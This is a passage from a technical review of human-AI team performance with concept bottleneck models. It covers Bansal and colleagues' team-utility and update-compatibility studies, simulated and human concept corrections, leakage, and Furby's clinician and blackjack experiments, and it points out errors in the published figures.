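A less accurate model can lead to better team results, as a made-up example shows. The person who never errs accepts a label when the model's confidence is above her 75% threshold and solves the other cases herself. Model A is 90% confident in half of its labels and 70% confident in the rest, and its confidence is accurate, so it is right 80% of the time. She earns an average of 0.8 per case on the half she accepts and 0.5 on the half she solves, or 0.65 overall. Raising the 70% to 74% would make the model more accurate but leave her average unchanged, because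 she would still solve those cases herself. Model B is 90% confident in seven tenths of its labels and 50% confident in the rest, and its confidence is also accurate. It is right only 78% of the time, but her average rises to 0.71 because she can accept more of its labels.

With model B, she solves fewer cases herself, which saves her time but lowers the share of her decisions that are right from 95% with model A to 93%. Bansal and colleagues measure utility, which takes human effort into account, so a higher score in their study doesn't necessarily mean the team is more accurate.

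They trained models directly for expected team utility and compared them with models trained in the standard way, for accurate probabilities. The table gives their results for linear models on four real datasets, with λ = 0.5, β = 1 and a person who never makes mistakes.

| Dataset | Model accuracy | Expected utility | Realised utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (FICO) | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
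| German credit | 75.4% → 73.9% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Deaths in hospital | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |

Expected utility rose on every dataset except German credit, but accuracy fell on all four. Realised utility, which counts whether each decision was right, also fell on all four, and did so again when Bansal and colleagues used small neural networks.

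The two measures can diverge because expected utility rises with the model's confidence in a right label, while the realised payoff does not. With β = 1, accepting a right label counts as 0.6 if the model was 80% confident and 0.9 if it was 95% confident, but the realised payoff is 1 in both cases. Training can therefore raise expected utility just by making the model more confident in labels that were already right. Bansal and colleagues suspected that training had failed to find the best model, so they also searched exhaustively through linear models on simplified, two-feature versions of the data, and found that the mismatch remained.

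The credit risk result is the oddest. The new model was uncertain about every case, so the person would solve them all, for a utility of exactly 0.5. That is slightly above the original model's expected utility of 0.487 but below its realised utility of 0.575, so the new training removed a benefit the original model had provided.

Realised utility did rise from 0.593 to 0.654 on a synthetic dataset that Bansal and colleagues built to illustrate their argument, while accuracy fell by 16.5 points. So the most accurate model isn't always the most useful one, but the study gives little reason to think that this training method would find a more useful model on real data.

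These results assume a simulated person who is equally accurate on every case, always chooses the better option and takes the model's stated confidence at face value. Bansal and colleagues call for studies with real people, and warn that accepting confident labels without further thought could be dangerous in practice.

### Learning where a model fails

People can also learn from experience when a model tends to be wrong, instead of relying on its stated confidence. A driver, for example, might learn to take over from an autopilot in strong sun glare. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls the line between a model's successes and failures its error boundary, and tests how well people learn it.

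Online workers played a game in which they decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from a model called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Pressing a "compute" button always produced the right answer but earned nothing. The rule for which objects were defective was random, so participants could only do well by learning when Marvin failed. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, always accepting its advice earns nothing on average, since 0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16.

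For one participant, Marvin failed on small circles. The participant first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and made most of the mistakes before about round 45. Overall, participants scored lower when the failures followed a two-part rule, such as "red squares or small circles", than a one-part rule. Scores also tended to be lower when the objects had more visible features.

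Random errors made learning even harder. In one condition, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't. Only about half of the participants chose the better action, and practice hardly helped. Bansal and colleagues conclude that teams with equally accurate models can perform very differently, depending on how simple and regular the models' errors are.

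The game probably makes learning look easier than it is. Participants found out after every round whether they were right, which radiologists rarely do, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam. Evidence of this kind is also still limited, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

After a model is updated, what people learned about the old one may no longer be true. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues introduce the idea of a compatible update, which fits users' experience with the old model. They measure compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. A shorter version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes an experiment with 150 rounds of the same kind of game. After 75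 rounds, an update raised the model's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Compatible updates improved the team's performance, but updates that introduced new errors hurt it, even though the model had become more accurate.

Suppose a participant in the Marvin game knows exactly which 20 of 100 objects the model gets wrong. She accepts its advice on the other 80 and, under the game's payoffs, earns $3.20. An update then fixes 10 of the errors and introduces 5 new ones, so the model is now right on 85 objects. Until she notices, she keeps accepting its advice on the same 80 objects, but 5 of those answers are now wrong, and she earns $2.20. She gains nothing from the 10 fixes because she still presses "compute" for those objects. Her accuracy falls from 100% to 95% while the model's rises by 5 points, so the pass-through is −1.

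The harm may be temporary, because she can earn $3.40 once she has learned the new errors. Performance in the experiment also stabilised after the disruption. Outside a game, recovery time presumably depends on how often people find out that they were wrong.

On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that standard retraining didn't produce compatible updates, even when more training data made the model more accurate. They propose giving the new model an extra penalty during training for errors that the old model didn't make. A developer can set the size of the penalty, and usually gives up some accuracy for more compatibility. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the penalty to individual users, and the gains varied widely among them.

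A CBM's users could face the same difficulty after a developer uses their corrections to retrain the encoder. If the new encoder finds striped chests more reliably but starts to miss warm-coloured eyebrows, a user who has learned to check only the chest will overlook the new errors. An override on a single photograph can't cause this, because it doesn't change the encoder.

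## How much do corrections raise the model's own accuracy?

Researchers know much more about p, the accuracy of a CBM's label after overrides, than about what people do with that label. Their figures for p come mostly from simulations in which a program corrects the model's concepts. The gains can be large, but they depend heavily on the model, on which concepts are corrected and on whether the program's corrections are always right.

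### The standard test

The test starts with a trained CBM and a set of cases that the model hasn't seen. A program measures the error of the model's labels with no corrections. It then replaces the predicted value of one concept with the dataset's value, runs f again and measures the error again. Next it corrects a second concept while keeping the first correction, and it continues until it has replaced them all. If S is the set of concepts corrected so far, then

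error(S) = average of L(true label, f(dataset values for S, predicted values for the rest))

where L is a measure of error that suits the task, such as 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The usual result is a plot of this error against the number of corrected concepts.

Koh and colleagues ran the test on x-rays and birds in 2020. Their x-ray models used ten concepts to grade arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. After the program corrected two concepts, the root mean square error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. This error is roughly the typical distance between the predicted and the true grade.

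The bird models took more corrections to improve. They got 20% to 24% of species wrong before any corrections, and the error fell substantially only after the program had corrected several groups of concepts. The 112 bird concepts form 28 groups, each covering one property, such as wing colour, so a single query settles whether the wing is red, black or any other colour.

The order of the corrections may explain part of the difference. For x-rays, the program followed an order that Koh and colleagues had worked out on separate data, but for birds it chose groups of concepts at random. The encoder was wrong on only about 3% of bird concepts, or three to four out of 112 per photograph, so most random queries probably confirmed a value that was already right. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that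 a baseline bird model needed an average of 13 corrections per photograph to go from about 68% to 90% accuracy. If each correction covered a whole group, the model needed corrections to nearly half of the groups.

The gain also depends on how developers train the model, including whether they train f on the dataset's concept values or on the encoder's predictions. Koh and colleagues found that an f trained on the dataset's values was slightly less accurate than one trained on predictions when there were no corrections, but more accurate once the program had replaced every concept. This is expected, because each version does best on the kind of input it was trained on. One x-ray model, trained with very little emphasis on getting the concepts right, became slightly less accurate when the program corrected them. In another comparison, corrections helped less when f was linear than when it was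 a small neural network, although the models were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. A model's accuracy before corrections is therefore a poor guide to how much it will gain from them.

### "Human intervention" in 2026

Researchers still use versions of this test. In the "human intervention" version in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, a program adds a phrase typical of the image's true class. The table gives the results.

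| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after adding one phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 60.6% | 72.8% |
| Everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-100) | 62.3% | 75.2% |
| Birds (CUB) | 41.7% | 55.5% |

The gains of 12 to 14 points from a single phrase apply only to images from the 20 bird species that the model got wrong most often, out of 200 in the dataset. If those 20 species supply about a tenth of the photographs, a gain of 13.8 points on them amounts to about 1.4 points on the full test set.

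The phrase is also a very strong hint. A program ranks the phrases for each class by erasing them from captions one at a time and recording how far the score for that class drops. It doesn't check whether the photograph shows the feature. It is perhaps more surprising that over 44% of these bird photographs still got the wrong label despite this hint.

### Which concept to correct

A person will rarely check 28 groups of concepts, so it matters which ones she checks first. A common rule is to start with the concept the encoder predicts with the least confidence. Singhi and colleagues found that this worked significantly better than choosing at random. According to them, Shin and colleagues compared such rules extensively in 2023, looking at both the resources needed to run them and the resulting accuracy.

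The concept a model is least certain about may hardly affect its prediction. The sparrow model from the first section, for example, has weights of 2.0, 0.4 and −1.2. Its encoder might give the graded values in this table for a Savannah sparrow with a striped chest, a white throat and no warm colour in the eyebrow.

| Concept | Predicted value, v | Weight, w | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
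| Striped chest | −0.7 | 2.0 | 1.02 |
| White throat | +0.1 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Warm eyebrow | −0.8 | −1.2 | 0.43 |

The score is −1.4 + 0.04 + 0.96 = −0.40, so the label is Le Conte's. The throat is the most uncertain concept because its value is closest to zero. Correcting it raises the score only to −0.04, so the label stays wrong. Correcting the chest raises the score to 3.0 and fixes the label.

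The last column shows how to choose the chest as the concept to check without knowing the answer. If (1 + v)/2 is the chance that the feature is present, checking a concept changes the score by |w| × (1 − v²) on average. This is large only if the encoder is unsure and the concept has a large weight. The procedure of Chauhan and colleagues, described earlier, uses the same idea.

In an ordinary CBM, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged, even though a bird with white wings is more likely to have a white belly. Singhi and colleagues add a small network that has learned which concepts go together. After each correction, it updates the concepts the person hasn't already settled, and the program uses the new values to choose its next question. They report that the network can cut the corrections needed for a given accuracy by over 70%. A wrong answer would presumably affect related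 concepts too.

### When the answers are wrong

The program in the standard test never makes a mistake, and on birds it has another advantage, because CUB's concept labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph. Each species has its own combination of the 112 concepts, so a full set of corrections identifies the species. If f has learned from these labels, the bird curve should end close to 100% however poor the encoder is. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) explains that two x-rays with the same arthritis grade, by contrast, can have different concept labels. The x-ray results are more realistic in this respect, because most of the concept values came from a single radiologist's reading.

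A person who overrides concepts by eye can easily make them less accurate. When a concept is either present or absent, an override is right only if the model's value was wrong. Suppose the encoder gets 4 of 112 concepts wrong. Someone who fixes 3 of these but also changes 5 correct values raises the number of errors from 4 to 6. Overrides improve the concepts only if more than half of them correct an error, which is hard when the encoder is already right about 97% of the time.

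### Asking an expert only when it helps

A model can take the expert's mistakes into account when it chooses what to ask. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, give each concept predictor one extra output, which means "ask the expert". Training penalises the model for its own errors, for the expert's errors on the concepts it hands over, and by a fixed cost λ for every question. Ideally, the model asks when

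λ + chance that the expert is wrong < chance that the model is wrong

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a concept and the expert a 20% chance. With λ = 0.05, asking the expert gives a total of 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, which is below the model's 0.30, so asking is worthwhile. With λ = 0.15, the total is 0.35, so the model keeps its own value. The model can hand over the final label to the expert in the same way.

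No experts worked with the model in these experiments. On an artificial dataset, Pugnana and colleagues simulated experts who were right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. On CUB, they drew the answers about concepts at random, based on the uncertainty the original annotators had recorded, a method from a 2023 paper by Collins and colleagues. The simulated expert always knew the species. They used labels from real people only for CIFAR-10H, a set of everyday photographs, and those people had labelled the images without seeing the model. For this dataset, the answers about concepts were always right.

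On the artificial dataset, getting every concept right removed only about half of the label errors. When the penalty for asking an expert was so high that the model predicted nearly everything itself, about 83% of labels were right. When there was no penalty and the model could hand over concepts but not the label, every concept was right and label accuracy was 91% to 93%. Accuracy reached 100% when the model could also hand over the label, but only because an expert who was never wrong then supplied every label.

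On the bird images, when the human answers could be wrong, a model that could hand over concepts to a person did no better than one that could hand over only the label. Its concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%. This may be because some concepts were hard for anyone to see. In one photograph of a Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow, for example, grass partly covered the underparts and the back was barely visible, so several of the five concepts the model asked about were hard to judge.

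Any rule that looks for concepts the encoder is unsure about is likely to pick features that are hidden or blurred, and a person can't see those either. A program that looks up the species' usual belly colour can still answer, so the advantage of these rules over random questions is probably smaller with real people. Koh and colleagues avoided part of this problem by correcting a bird concept only if the relevant part of the bird was visible.

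Even perfect answers can't supply a concept the model lacks. In the CIFAR-10H experiment, the concepts did not distinguish deer from cats. Accuracy was 90.7% when the model could leave only the concepts to a human, and 98.4% when it could also leave the label.

### How leakage undermines a correction

When important concepts are missing, the model tends to encode their information in the values of other concepts. Suppose a bird model has no concept for bill shape. The encoder might learn to output 0.9 for "white throat" if the bill is thick and 0.7 if it is thin. A user would read both values as "white throat", but f can use the difference to distinguish the bills. This is leakage, where predicted concept values carry information about the label beyond what the concepts' names describe.

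Leakage can make a model more accurate but human overrides less useful. Suppose the model's value for "white throat" is 0.7 and also encodes information about the bill. A user who correctly sets the value to 1 erases that information. This leaves f with less information, and f may never have learned to handle a value of exactly 1.

In the extreme case, the concepts' names mean nothing. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier findings that a CBM with enough concepts can be accurate even when its concept layer consists of random numbers. This is possible because a linear f can recover the original image features from enough random mixtures of them, just as you can work out x and y from x + y and x − 2y. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that the number of random concepts needed grows in proportion to the number of image features. Setting one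 of those random values to "striped chest" would have no sensible effect, so high accuracy before overrides is no evidence that overrides will work.

### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, which is what most researchers who write about leakage want to do. Real datasets rarely have labels for every concept that matters, so a model restricted to the labelled concepts will be inaccurate, and few people will choose an inaccurate model just because its reasoning is easy to follow.

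Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the named concepts leave out, and the information about each named concept stays in the part of the model that an override changes. To encourage this, training penalizes wrong labels when every concept has its true value. Without such a penalty, some leaky models hardly responded to corrections.

The main example uses only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A strict CBM got 47.6% of species right. A leaky one, with 500 extra unnamed values alongside the concepts, got 73.3% and predicted the named concepts about as well. After several corrections, the leaky model was more accurate than the strict model with all 22 concepts corrected.

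The two models seemed to use the concepts in similar ways. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five most heavily weighted inputs in the leaky model with those in the strict one. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.45 shared by two strict models trained from different random starting points. Without the special penalty, the overlap was only 2.

This is good evidence that overrides can work despite leakage. However, the leaky model's lead of nearly 26 points comes from unnamed values, which a user can't check or correct. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with missing concepts can't fully explain the label either, and is less accurate. That is a fair answer if the aim is an accurate model, but for someone deciding whether to accept a particular label, it matters more how often the unnamed values cause the mistakes, which the experiment didn't measure.

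### Correcting only some of the concepts

The special penalty covers the case where someone corrects every concept, but in practice people correct a few. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, shows that correctly overriding only some concepts can make the label worse, even when leakage is arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions for being benign.

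Their proof uses a model with one named concept, C, and one missing factor, U. Each is 0 or 1, and the true answer is C + bU. With b = 3, the example works as follows:

1. The true values are C = 1 and U = 0, so the right answer is 1.
2. The encoder wrongly predicts C = 0. The model doesn't store U directly. It stores whether U is the same as the predicted concept, and here the stored value is "same".
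3. From C = 0 and "same", f works out that U = 0 and answers 0, which is off by 1.
4. The user correctly changes C to 1. The stored value is still "same", so f now works out that U = 1 and answers 1 + 3 = 4, which is off by 3.

The correction removed a small error and created a larger one, which grows with b. Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that benign leakage can't guarantee useful overrides, because their usefulness also depends on how f uses the information. The proof confirms this and shows that the error after an override can be arbitrarily large.

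Verghese and colleagues tested how often this happens in trained models. They trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With the penalty for the fully corrected case, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average loss, the measure of error used in training. But in 91.2% of the correction sequences, the loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding a second penalty, for any single correction that increases the loss, reduced this share to 51.4%. The models' accuracy before corrections stayed at about 78%.

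The 91.2% makes the harm look worse than it is, because a sequence counts if the loss rises even slightly at any one of its 50 steps. The worst increase in loss averaged only 0.0054 with the first penalty and 0.0004 with both, and increases that small may not change any label. These are averages over many photographs, though, so they could hide larger harm in individual cases. Harm was also more common when the concept set left out more of the information needed for the label, as concept sets outside research datasets usually do.

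### Photographs unlike the training data

Models make more concept errors on images that differ from their training images. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared in one kind of place during training and another during testing. Their CBMs got about 7% of concepts wrong, roughly twice the rate on ordinary photographs, and 48% to 50% of species wrong. An ordinary network did worse on species, at 63%, because it relied more on the backgrounds.

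In principle, corrections should be especially useful here, since there are more errors to fix. For a strict CBM, a full set of corrections removes the effect of the strange background, because f receives only the concepts. A leaky model also passes f unnamed information from the photograph, and correcting the concepts doesn't remove it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may severely weaken corrections on unfamiliar data, a problem he and his colleagues named "leakage poisoning" in 2025. His defence of leakage doesn't try to rebut this, although users have most reason to step in on unfamiliar cases.

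### From the curve to a decision

A simulated curve is best read as the upper part of the range of accuracy that a careful person could reach by correcting the same concepts in the same model. A person can exceed it, because someone who already knows the species can keep changing concepts until the model's label matches her answer, even if some of the concepts end up wrong. That would raise the model's accuracy after overrides to 100% without improving any decisions.

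The curve also doesn't show what people do with the corrected label. If the pass-through were 0.30, as in the earlier example, the 22 points that the bird model gained from 13 corrections per photograph would add only 6.6 points to the team's accuracy.

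## What happened when real people made the corrections?

Programs supplied nearly all the corrections described so far. Furby and colleagues ran two experiments, one with clinicians and one with blackjack players, which they call the first studies of people doing a joint task with a CBM. Participants could override the concepts themselves. *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, 2025) describes both experiments in more detail. Larger experiments followed in 2026, but these two are useful because they track the concepts, the model's labels and people's decisions separately.

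### The two experiments

Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology, both consultants and trainees, from across Wales, looked at the same ten photographs. They judged whether each showed malignant melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". It labelled 88.5% of its test images correctly, but only 7 of the 10 photographs in the experiment.

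All twelve clinicians saw the model's label and its concepts, with a slider beside each concept. They could set a concept anywhere from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and the model immediately recomputed its label. Six also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that contributed to each concept's value. No one judged the photographs without the model, so the experiment can't show whether the model helped.

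The blackjack experiment had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students. Each played 15 games, the first without the model. On each move they could take another card, stop, or surrender the hand for a smaller loss. The researchers scored each move against a published strategy guide, so luck didn't affect the score. The concepts covered the total of the player's cards, whether an ace counted as 11, and the dealer's face-up card.

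The researchers trained two blackjack models, an accurate one on pictures of an ordinary deck and an inaccurate one on pictures in which the aces and sevens had a different design. All participants played with the ordinary deck, so the inaccurate model often misread their aces and sevens. Four groups of 13 people used each model. The first group saw only the model's label, the second also saw three concepts, the third saw all the concepts with sliders, and the fourth had sliders and saliency maps.

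The accurate model labelled 98.9% of test images correctly and the inaccurate one 81.3%, a difference of 17.6 percentage points. The published paper doesn't say which images the 81.3% refers to, but Furby confirms that both models were tested on the ordinary deck, like the one the players saw. The test images contained equal numbers of each label, including "bust", which isn't a move a player can choose, so the difference on the hands people played may have been larger or smaller.

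### Who overrode what

Many people never used the sliders. Seven of the 12 clinicians used them, on 32 of the 120 judgements. Of the 52 blackjack players who had sliders, 23 used them, on 60 moves. The standard errors in the paper imply that these 52 people made roughly 1,200 moves with the model's help, so they overrode concepts on about one move in twenty.

Furby and colleagues counted an override as a correction if the person changed the concept only once on that case and moved it almost all the way to 0 or 1. They counted everything else as exploration, such as moving a slider back and forth to see how the label would change.

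| Group | Overrides | Counted as corrections | Changed the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, sliders | 82 | 48 | 12 |
| Clinicians, sliders and saliency maps | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Accurate blackjack model, sliders | 55 | 11 | 8 |
| Accurate blackjack model, sliders and saliency maps | 29 | 0 | 5 |
| Inaccurate blackjack model, sliders | 73 | 47 | 8 |
| Inaccurate blackjack model, sliders and saliency maps | 86 | 25 | 8 |

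People made more corrections when there was more to correct, which suggests that they weren't moving sliders at random. The number of overrides also fell as the experiments went on, except on hands where the blackjack model had misread a concept. The classification is rough, though, because a clinician who was fairly sure that a lesion was scaly and moved the slider to 0.8 would count as exploring.

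Furby suggests that clinicians with saliency maps made few overrides because they had already learned enough about the model from the maps. But only three clinicians with maps and four without made any overrides, so the difference may just reflect who was in each group.

The sliders may have helped people learn where the model went wrong. In optional comments at the end of the blackjack experiment, 12 of the 26 people who had the inaccurate model and sliders described part of the model's problem, compared with 4 of the 26 who had the same model without sliders. One person with label-only support wrote that the model "seemed to always assume an ace was 1". The gap between the groups is some evidence that sliders improve functional specificity, since more people with sliders could name the part of the model that failed. However, people with sliders also saw every concept, while the others saw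 three or none, so the extra concepts may explain the gap.

### Better concepts, but mostly not better labels

Overrides often made the concept values more accurate. Furby measured this with precision (the share of concepts marked present that are present) and recall (the share of present concepts that are marked present). For the inaccurate blackjack model, overrides raised precision by 15% to 20% and also raised recall. Among clinicians, only those without saliency maps raised precision. Overrides lowered precision for the accurate blackjack model, as you would expect when people experiment with values that are already right.

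People's corrections mostly did not improve the model's labels. When clinicians made one to three overrides on a photograph, the label was about as accurate afterwards as before. The accurate blackjack model was already right on every move where someone overrode a concept, so overrides could not improve it. After one to three overrides, it was right on 90% to 100% of those moves. Only the inaccurate blackjack model improved, and only in some cases. Few people made more than four overrides on a case, so the results for higher numbers of overrides are sometimes based on a single move.

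Furby and colleagues conclude that the models and the people relied on different concepts. They cite a 2023 study by Barker and colleagues, in which the concepts people picked as relevant to identifying birds were less useful to a model than the ones the model selected.

The skin model may well rely on different concepts from the clinicians, but the experiment doesn't show that it does. About half of the clinicians' overrides were exploratory, and there is no reason to expect those to improve a label. A fairer test would look only at the 48 corrections, but the paper doesn't report how those affected label accuracy. The blackjack results fit a simpler explanation, that overrides help when a model makes concept errors people can easily see, such as misreading a seven. This is also the situation most like the simulated tests.

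### What happened to the team's accuracy

The clinicians were right on 78.3% of their judgements, compared with 70% for the model. The seven who used overrides scored 78.6% and the five who didn't scored 78.0%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.46). Clinicians with saliency maps scored 81.7% and those without scored 75.0%, but this difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

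The paper doesn't report how often clinicians were right when the label was right (r) and when it was wrong (s), but its figures allow an estimate. With two possible answers, the share of cases in which people agree with the model is

agreement = p·r + (1 − p)(1 − s)

The clinicians agreed with the model's initial label 77.5% of the time. Given their accuracy of 78.3% and a p of 70%, they accepted about 90% of the model's right labels (r) and rejected about 51% of its wrong ones (s). If they treated a better model's labels the same way, pass-through would be about 0.4. But they all judged the same ten photographs, and the model was wrong on only three, so s might be quite different with other photographs.

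The blackjack experiment allows a more direct calculation of pass-through, because it had two models of different accuracy. The accuracies and standard errors in the table come from Furby and colleagues, who don't calculate pass-through themselves. The last column is calculated here by dividing each difference by the 17.6-point gap in accuracy between the models.

| What people had, and whether they used sliders | Accurate model | Inaccurate model | Difference | Pass-through |
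|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.6% (±2.7) | 78.1% (±3.2) | 6.5 | 0.37 |
| Label and three concepts | 91.0% (±2.4) | 81.4% (±1.6) | 9.6 | 0.55 |
| Sliders, used | 83.8% (±2.9) | 84.3% (±1.8) | −0.5 | −0.03 |
| Sliders, not used | 86.6% (±3.3) | 75.7% (±4.6) | 10.9 | 0.62 |
| Sliders and saliency maps, used | 83.4% (±6.4) | 86.6% (±3.6) | −3.2 | −0.18 |
| Sliders and saliency maps, not used | 83.4% (±2.4) | 83.5% (±2.9) | −0.1 | −0.01 |

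People who used the sliders scored about 84% with either model (third row), but it is unclear whether their corrections made up for the inaccurate model's mistakes, because they chose to use the sliders. Someone who bothers to correct a misread card may also think harder about every other move, and might have scored 84% without any sliders. People who had the same sliders and ignored them scored only 75.7% with the inaccurate model, which could reflect the lack of overrides or a lack of interest in the game.

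The groups are also small, with 13 people each, and the 23 people who used sliders were spread over four groups. The −0.5 in the third row has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the pass-through could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4.

Counting everyone who had sliders, whether or not they used them, avoids the self-selection. The paper doesn't give the averages for this comparison, but they follow from the equal group sizes and the overall average of 83.6%. People with sliders averaged about 83%, compared with about 81% for people with label-only support and 86% for people who saw three concepts. Being able to override concepts therefore brought no visible advantage over only seeing a few of them. The gap between 83% and 86% may be due to chance, or the full list of concepts may have been harder to use than a short one.

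Across all 104 people, teams averaged about 86% accuracy with the accurate model and 81% with the inaccurate one. Model accuracy therefore differed by 17.6 points and team accuracy by about 5. By the same method, that is an overall pass-through of roughly 0.3, though sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5.

Most of the loss seems to come from disuse. With the inaccurate model, the teams were about as accurate as the model alone. With the accurate model, they were about 13 points less accurate than if they had followed every label. Many players had their own ideas about blackjack, and one complained that the model "did not fit into my existing strategies". The score may be a little unfair to them, since a move that departs from the strategy guide can still win.

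Participants did better with a model than without one, when they scored 74.4%. But each person played only one game without a model, and it always came first, so part of the improvement may be due to practice.

### Mistakes in the published figures

The published accuracy table appears to contain several mistakes. It gives 83.3% for people who used overrides and 84.7% for people who didn't, but the text describes the opposite trend. The two figures are almost certainly swapped, because all four groups of people who used overrides scored at least 83.4%, so their average can't be 83.3%. Swapped back, the figures show that people who used overrides were 1.4 points more accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

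The table's rows for all users of the accurate model and all users of the inaccurate model are also copies of the rows for label-only support. They give a difference of 6.5 points, somewhat larger than the 5 points calculated above.

Two tables in Furby's thesis can't both be right, unless they count accuracy in different ways. One reports accuracy by how skilled people said they were at blackjack. In that table, every skill level averaged at least 89% with the accurate model, but going by the other table, the average for these same people should be about 86%.

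The accuracy figures don't fit well with the agreement figures either. People who saw three concepts from the accurate model agreed with its label on 84.5% of moves and were right on 91.0%. If the label was right on 98.9% of moves, anyone who disagreed with it was nearly always wrong, so accuracy should exceed agreement by about one point at most. The model may have been less accurate on the hands people played than on the test images, in which case the 17.6-point figure used to calculate pass-through would be wrong too.

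### More agreement with the model

The main positive result for overrides is that people agreed with the model more when they used overrides. Furby and colleagues treat this agreement as a measure of trust, although in Lee and See's terms it is closer to reliance. Some of the agreement is also coincidence, because a clinician who ignores the model will often reach the same answer.

People agreed with the model on 77.1% of blackjack moves without overrides, and with at least one of the labels it had shown on 86.7% of moves with overrides. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.041), but a person who tries several slider settings may see several labels and so have more chances to match one. Agreement with a single label rose less, from 46 of the 60 moves before the overrides to 50 afterwards.

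The same problem is clearer in the clinicians' results. On the 32 photographs with overrides, they agreed with the initial label 21 times and the final label 21 times. They agreed with at least one of the two 25 times, which the paper describes as an increase in trust of nearly 13 percentage points. But there were only two possible labels, so whenever an override changed the label, the clinician's answer had to match either the initial or the final one.

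The paper also concludes that clinicians who made no overrides trusted the model too much, because they agreed with it 81.8% of the time when it was only 70% accurate. But the percentages show that the comparison is between 88 photographs without overrides and 32 with them, not between clinicians. Most of the clinicians who used overrides contributed to both groups. Someone who already agrees with a label has little reason to change the concepts behind it, so agreement was bound to be higher on photographs without overrides.

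In the blackjack experiment, the paper mistakenly compares people's agreement with the models' concept accuracies (99.8% and 96.4%) instead of their label accuracies (98.9% and 81.3%). People agreed with the inaccurate model on 74.6% of moves, which is about 7 points below its label accuracy but 22 points below its concept accuracy.

The evidence that showing people concepts helps was somewhat stronger. Across both blackjack models, people who saw three concepts were more accurate than people shown only labels (p = 0.042) and agreed with the model more often (p = 0.036). However, the researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. All five statistically significant results had p-values between 0.03 and 0.042. Two-tailed tests would double these values, putting all five above the usual threshold of 0.05.

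### Editing the whole model

People have had more success improving a model's output when their edits applied to more than one case. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) describes a way to turn an existing neural network into a CBM and let people edit the weights in f. Unlike an override, such an edit changes how much a concept counts in every photograph.

Suppose a model has only seen keyboards in photographs that also contain a cat. With made-up weights, its score for "keyboard" might be

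score = 1.0 × (keys) + 1.5 × (cat)

If a present concept counts as +1 and an absent one as −1, a photograph of a keyboard without a cat scores 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the model rejects the right label. Overriding a concept wouldn't help, because both values are already correct. Setting the cat's weight to zero raises the score to 1.0 and also fixes every other photograph with the same problem.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this with 30 volunteers, all machine learning researchers or practitioners. In each of nine scenarios like the keyboards and cats, a volunteer saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for a class and chose which to remove. The volunteers didn't know what was wrong with the training photographs, and learned only at the end how their choices had affected accuracy. They removed between three and four concepts per scenario on average, in about 34 seconds.

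| Change to the model | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Removing concepts at random | 60.4% |
| Removing the concepts volunteers chose | 71.9% |
| Removing the best concepts, one at a time, using test data | 74.0% |
| Retraining f on the new kind of photograph | 82.4% |

Each of the 30 volunteers improved the model on average across the scenarios, and 8 improved it in every scenario. The gain of 9.9 points was over 80% of the gain achieved by a program that checked each removal against test data. A version of the model that adds unnamed information from the image to the concepts gained almost as much, at 9.4 points. Furby reports that Midavaine and colleagues later repeated the study.

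This task suits people well. You don't need to examine photographs to know that a cat is not part of a keyboard, and a single good decision affects hundreds of cases. But the figures cover only the class with the misleading training photographs, so they don't show whether other classes became less accurate. The volunteers also never used the edited model to make decisions, so the study didn't measure how accurate people and the model would be together.

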